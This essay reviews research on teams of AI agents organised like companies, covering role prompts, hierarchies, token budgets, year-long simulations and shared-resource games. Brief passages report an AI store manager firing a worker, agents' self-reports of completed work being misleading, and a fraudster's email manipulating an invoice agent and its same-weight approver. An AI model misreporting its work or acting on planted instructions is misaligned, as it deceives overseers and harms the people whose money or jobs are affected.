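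An episode from August is more informative than the losses. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's lateness rules itself, but had forgotten them and needed a reminder before it acted. These rules were firm-specific knowledge that the company didn't have to extract from anyone's head or find in an old email, yet Luna still didn't apply them as the late shifts accumulated.

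## Coordination among agents organised like a company

A human shop might have had someone other than the manager enforce Luna's lateness rules. Developers have tried dividing work in this way among several software agents, which have job titles and sometimes a boss. The chief executive agent in Project Vend probably didn't help. Other teams of agents have done better, but researchers disagree about whether teams should copy the structure of a human company.

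### What a job title supplies

A multi-agent system runs several copies of a model, or several different models, and passes messages between them. The developer can give an agent a role with a prompt such as "You are the reviewer". This prompt doesn't explain reviewing, so the agent relies on what the model has learned about how reviewers read other people's work, look for faults and ask for changes. The developer's software controls everything else, such as which documents the reviewer receives and whether its objections have any effect. For example, a prompt can make an agent talk like a cautious approver, but only the software can hold a payment until the approver has seen the delivery record.

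*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), an influential early example, simulates a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a design, and each later role continues from the earlier work. Agents post their documents to a shared pool in fixed formats and subscribe to the kinds they need. They start work only when everything they depend on has arrived.

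To test the roles, the researchers added them one at a time on two programming tasks. The engineer alone produced programs that scored 1 out of 4, meaning they didn't work, and people had to make ten corrections. With the product manager, architect and project manager added, the score rose to 4 and the corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But each new role also added a document and more computation, so an engineer told to write the requirements and design first might have done as well alone.

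Whatever the model had learned about reviewing code, agents in early versions of MetaGPT reviewed it and still missed errors that became obvious when the program ran. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues then made the engineer agent write tests, run them and try again up to three times. On seven larger projects, this reduced the average number of human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Skills to Talent* that agents given only a role description tend to hallucinate abilities they don't have. Their system, OneManCompany, has a human chief executive and instead recruits ready-made agents that come with tools and test results. It completed 84.67% of the software projects in the PRDBench test, 15.48 percentage points more than the previous best system. That score reflects both the coding agents it recruited and the way they were organised. In *ORG-AGENT*, Zhuang,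 Zhang and colleagues (2026) spell out rules on authority and access for a single agent that serves many users.

### A chain of command

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a company structure. It compares a hierarchy with a flat team and a single agent. In the hierarchy, three executives decide what kind of specialist should handle a question and how much checking it needs. A drafter then writes an answer, which a reviewer and a specialist may improve. A "chief solutions officer" finalises the answer, and a compliance officer checks the format. In the flat team, all the agents except the compliance officer work as equals for up to three rounds of discussion.

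None of the tasks involves running a company. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MuSR questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer.

| Test and model | Single agent: score (tokens) | Flat team: score (tokens) | Hierarchy: score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, GPT-5 mini | 51.3 (2,778) | 50.3 (28,479) | 69.0 (11,408) |
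| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 (2,687) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
| MuSR, GPT-5 mini | 29.0 (1,603) | 62.5 (13,419) | 64.8 (7,195) |
| MuSR, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-5 mini | 31.3 (458) | 28.8 (15,683) | 63.4 (3,245) |
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |

A third and much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern as GPT-OSS-120B. In total, the hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons and always used fewer tokens, but it used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as a single agent.

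The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. On MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, the score for each answer is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the agent gave. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the agent writes an eight-word sentence containing it, precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.22. A team with one officer in charge of the final wording could therefore score higher without understanding the passage any better. On MuSR, where answers are marked right or wrong, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models. Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. They suggest that a short list of options leaves less for coordination to improve, but wording could also explain the smaller gains.

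When a SQuAD passage didn't contain the answer, the GPT-OSS-120B hierarchy declined to answer 37% of the time and guessed in the remaining cases, while the single agent and the flat team never declined. A clerk also needs to avoid guessing when a folder has no delivery record.

### Choosing roles in turn

Dochkina (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, after about 25,000 runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems at four levels of difficulty. They ranged from a security review to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the head of finance. Dochkina concentrated on four ways of organising a group:

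- Coordinator: one agent assigns all the roles, and the others work in parallel.
- Sequential: the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- Broadcast: the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all make a final choice at once.
- Shared: the agents can see who did what in earlier tasks, but they all choose at once without knowing the others' current plans.

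A separate model graded each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1 mini agents on the two hardest levels, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the second-hardest level, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767, a difference of 1.7 points out of 16. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed similar gaps. Under Sequential, Claude used about 37,000 tokens and GLM-5 used about 57,000.

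Increasing the number of agents from 64 to 256 barely changed quality (0.964 and 0.967) but raised the cost 4.6-fold, even though about 45% of the agents in the largest group did not take part. However, this experiment used the easiest tasks, on which 64 agents already scored close to the maximum. The smallest groups had four agents, so the study doesn't show whether one agent could have done the work alone. Dochkina acknowledges that no people graded the results and that model judges may prefer longer answers.

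The main comparison does not fully support the title's advice to drop roles. Sequential and Coordinator differ both in who chooses the roles and in whether agents can read each other's finished work, and Dochkina attributes much of Sequential's advantage to reading the finished work. A separate experiment with eight agents compared self-chosen and fixed roles more directly. Choosing their own roles raised the quality of the Claude agents' work from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered that of the GLM-5 agents from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. However, GLM-5 also did better under Sequential than under Coordinator, so seeing earlier work may matter more than who assigns the roles.

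### Two meanings of hierarchy

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different kinds of hierarchy. In OrgAgent, the drafter works from the executives' plan, the reviewer reads the draft, and the solutions officer works from the result, so the agents build on each other's finished work much as they do under Sequential. The executives also choose a specialist to suit each question, so the roles aren't completely fixed. Dochkina's Coordinator has a manager but no reviewer, and the workers can't see each other's work. Wang and colleagues' results favour ordered handovers with checking, and Dochkina's favour ordered handovers over a manager who only assigns work.

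Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Extra contributors can easily spoil a one-word answer, but they may improve a long plan that a judge marks for completeness. Settling the matter would require running both systems on the same tasks with the same number of tokens, which nobody seems to have done.

The steps in approving an invoice have a natural order. One agent could compare the purchase order with the delivery record, a second could check the supplier's bank details, and a third could approve the payment after reading both results. OrgAgent and Sequential could both support this arrangement. Under Shared, all three agents might choose to compare the documents, leaving the bank details unchecked.

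### When a team is worth its cost

A team of agents that uses more tokens than a single agent has an unfair advantage in a comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same overall token budget, tools and instructions. The study tested nine models on six kinds of task, using four team designs. In an independent team, agents work separately and software joins their results. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team discusses the task as equals, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

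| Task | Single agent's success (%) | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while others look into regulation and operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Minecraft, a game about collecting and combining materials, is a poor fit. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, arranging the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, and used up its budget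 on messages about the task.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Office tasks are a mild exception, and the command-line tasks show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain. The results for software and the command line are less certain because each setup was tested on only 20 tasks.

The study's figures on errors are easy to misread. It gives an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, whose coordinators check the work. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and don't count wrong answers. Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is:

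(1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

Independent teams therefore failed 18% more often, not 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as efficiency, error amplification no longer significantly predicted performance. But Wang and colleagues warn that agents can repeat and reinforce another agent's unsupported claim, and that a review stage doesn't always stop this.

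Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial example, the Research feature in Claude. A lead agent divides a question into parts, sends other agents to search in parallel, and can order another round if the results aren't good enough. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a team of Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may come from using more tokens. With equal budgets, Kim and colleagues' best teams improved web research by only 9%, though on a different test.

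Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI & Humans* that Anthropic's lessons closely resemble classic management advice. The lead agent has to give each of the other agents a clear objective, boundaries, an output format and guidance on tools, or they may return irrelevant results. Claude could surely have recited this advice, but Anthropic still had to design the system around it. Anthropic also found that teams are poorly suited to work in which the agents all need the same background information or depend heavily on each other, which fits the Minecraft results.

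Teams can also become too large to use tokens efficiently. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a November 2026 study of application development, token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications.

### A simulated year in a software company

Most of these tasks take minutes or hours, but a company has to keep track of its decisions for months. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year in a software company with 15 agents: a boss, managers and workers in three departments. Their framework, TaskWeave, divides the year's goals into plans for each quarter, month and week. At each level, agents write a plan, split it into tasks, summarise what happened and revise the plan.

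TaskWeave records plans, the tasks agents have delegated and the problems they have reported. It also stores finished work, noting who did it and which earlier results it used. Before an agent starts a task, the software finds the results the task depends on. An organisation chart limits who can delegate to whom. The model writes the plans and documents, but it has no memory of earlier work unless the software supplies it. SAP's organisational memory does a similar job for a company's rules, whereas TaskWeave mainly preserves plans and work.

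A separate model measured how well the agents kept to their plans by turning each plan into a checklist and estimating from the agents' summaries how much they had done. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents completed 82% of the monthly items on time and 93% eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, they completed only 58% of the weekly items on time and 68% eventually, and their monthly plans were too poorly structured to assess. The weaker models also tended to give too much work to a few roles, and the framework did not make up for their poor planning.

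These completion rates are a generous measure, because they depend on what the agents wrote about their own work, and Epoch's research experiments showed how misleading such accounts can be. The company had no equivalent of Vending-Bench's bank balance to show whether it would have survived. Because the main experiments changed the model but kept TaskWeave in place, they show that the framework isn't sufficient by itself, but not how much worse a good model would do without the memory.

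### Rules for a shared fishery

Agents in a company may also have to share a limited resource, such as a budget. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tests this with a lake of fish. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes it, the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and in each of 12 rounds every agent decides how much to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

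If five agents take 10 units each, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can catch 600 units over 12 rounds. If they take 15 each, the stock recovers only to 50:

(100 − 5 × 15) × 2 = 50

In the second round they want 75 units, which is more than the lake contains, so the fishery collapses after a total catch of 125.

The training text must contain plenty about overfishing, quotas and fines. Yet according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the shared resource, mostly because the others failed to work out the long-term consequences of their catch. Better reasoning may not be enough to fix this, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which models with stronger reasoning didn't reliably cooperate.

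A successor called GovSim-SelfGovern tests knowledge of rules and sanctions more directly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down.

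This shows that agents can design a suitable sanction and still not adopt it. But some of those laws expelled members, and in the harshest scenario fishing alone couldn't feed all five agents, so a vote against expulsion may reflect a moral objection rather than poor coordination. Agents did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves while voicing ethical concerns, and the researchers could influence how willing they were.

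*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta et al., 2025) made the problem more realistic by not telling agents exactly how their actions affected their rewards. The agents could monitor and punish each other and had to learn from the results. Some models sustained cooperation and formed norms much better than others. Most leading models have presumably read similar material about norms, so the differences may come from their reasoning ability or post-training.

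Unlike the lake, a company has people with the authority to impose a limit. If agents kept overspending a shared budget, a developer could block further payments. That would stop the overspending even if the agents had not learned to cooperate.

### Copied workers and human limits

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and expects firms run by it to coordinate far better than human ones. He is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right. A firm could copy its best engineer, including the engineer's tacit knowledge. Copies of the chief executive could replace middle managers, review every code change and report back to a central model that absorbs what they have learned. The copies could exchange internal representations instead of words, which Patel thinks would nearly eliminate miscommunication.

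Copying agents would make firm-specific knowledge much easier to spread, though somebody would still have to tell the first agent. Once that agent had learned about the supplier's December arrangement, every copy could know about it.

In current experiments, running agents on the same weights doesn't give them a shared understanding of the situation. Dochkina's agents all ran on one model, but under Shared they duplicated each other's roles because they couldn't see what the others were choosing. Kim and colleagues attribute many of the drawbacks of teamwork to having to compress each agent's knowledge of the situation into messages. Patel assumes that direct exchange will remove this limit, but none of these studies tested that assumption.

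Identical workers could also weaken the checks that companies depend on. A second signature on a payment is useful partly because two people notice different things and have different interests. If a fraudster's email persuades the agent that handles invoices, it may well persuade an approver with the same weights. Using a different model as the approver might help, as would a rule that someone must phone the supplier to confirm new bank details. Patel also worries about outside control, because managers who know everything about the firm would have a large advantage over shareholders who know little more than they do today. Patel thinks profits and losses would still be necessary to keep a firm's internal plans realistic.

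Dochkina argues that fixed jobs suit human limits that agents don't have. A person needs years of training to change from architect to analyst, while an agent needs only a different prompt. That is a good argument against permanent specialisation, but companies also use structure to order work, catch mistakes and limit what any one person can do. OrgAgent's reviewer and MetaGPT's tests suggest that agents still need such checks. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), a position paper, takes a middle view and proposes that developers adapt organisational principles to machines and weigh the benefit of each extra agent against its cost. Agents also have their own limits, and TaskWeave keeps records because a model can't remember a year's work unaided.

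### Separating pretraining from the rules

Nobody seems to have removed text about organisations from a pretraining corpus and then measured how well the resulting agents coordinate, so there is no proof that models learned to work in teams from reading about companies. The experiment would be difficult because bosses, deadlines and disputes over who is responsible appear in novels, news and forum threads as well as management books. Researchers would need a pair of models like the talkie twins, one of them trained without this text, and would then have to give both the same post-training and put them in identical teams.

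A simpler experiment could at least measure how much job titles help. Researchers could keep a team's messages, permissions and checks the same but call the reviewer "agent 4", or give the reviewer's work to an agent called the architect. If the team did worse, that would suggest the model's learned idea of a reviewer had been helping. That idea could still have come from post-training rather than pretraining, since developers now train models on recorded agent sessions. Base models would give a clearer answer if they could follow the team's rules well enough to finish the task.
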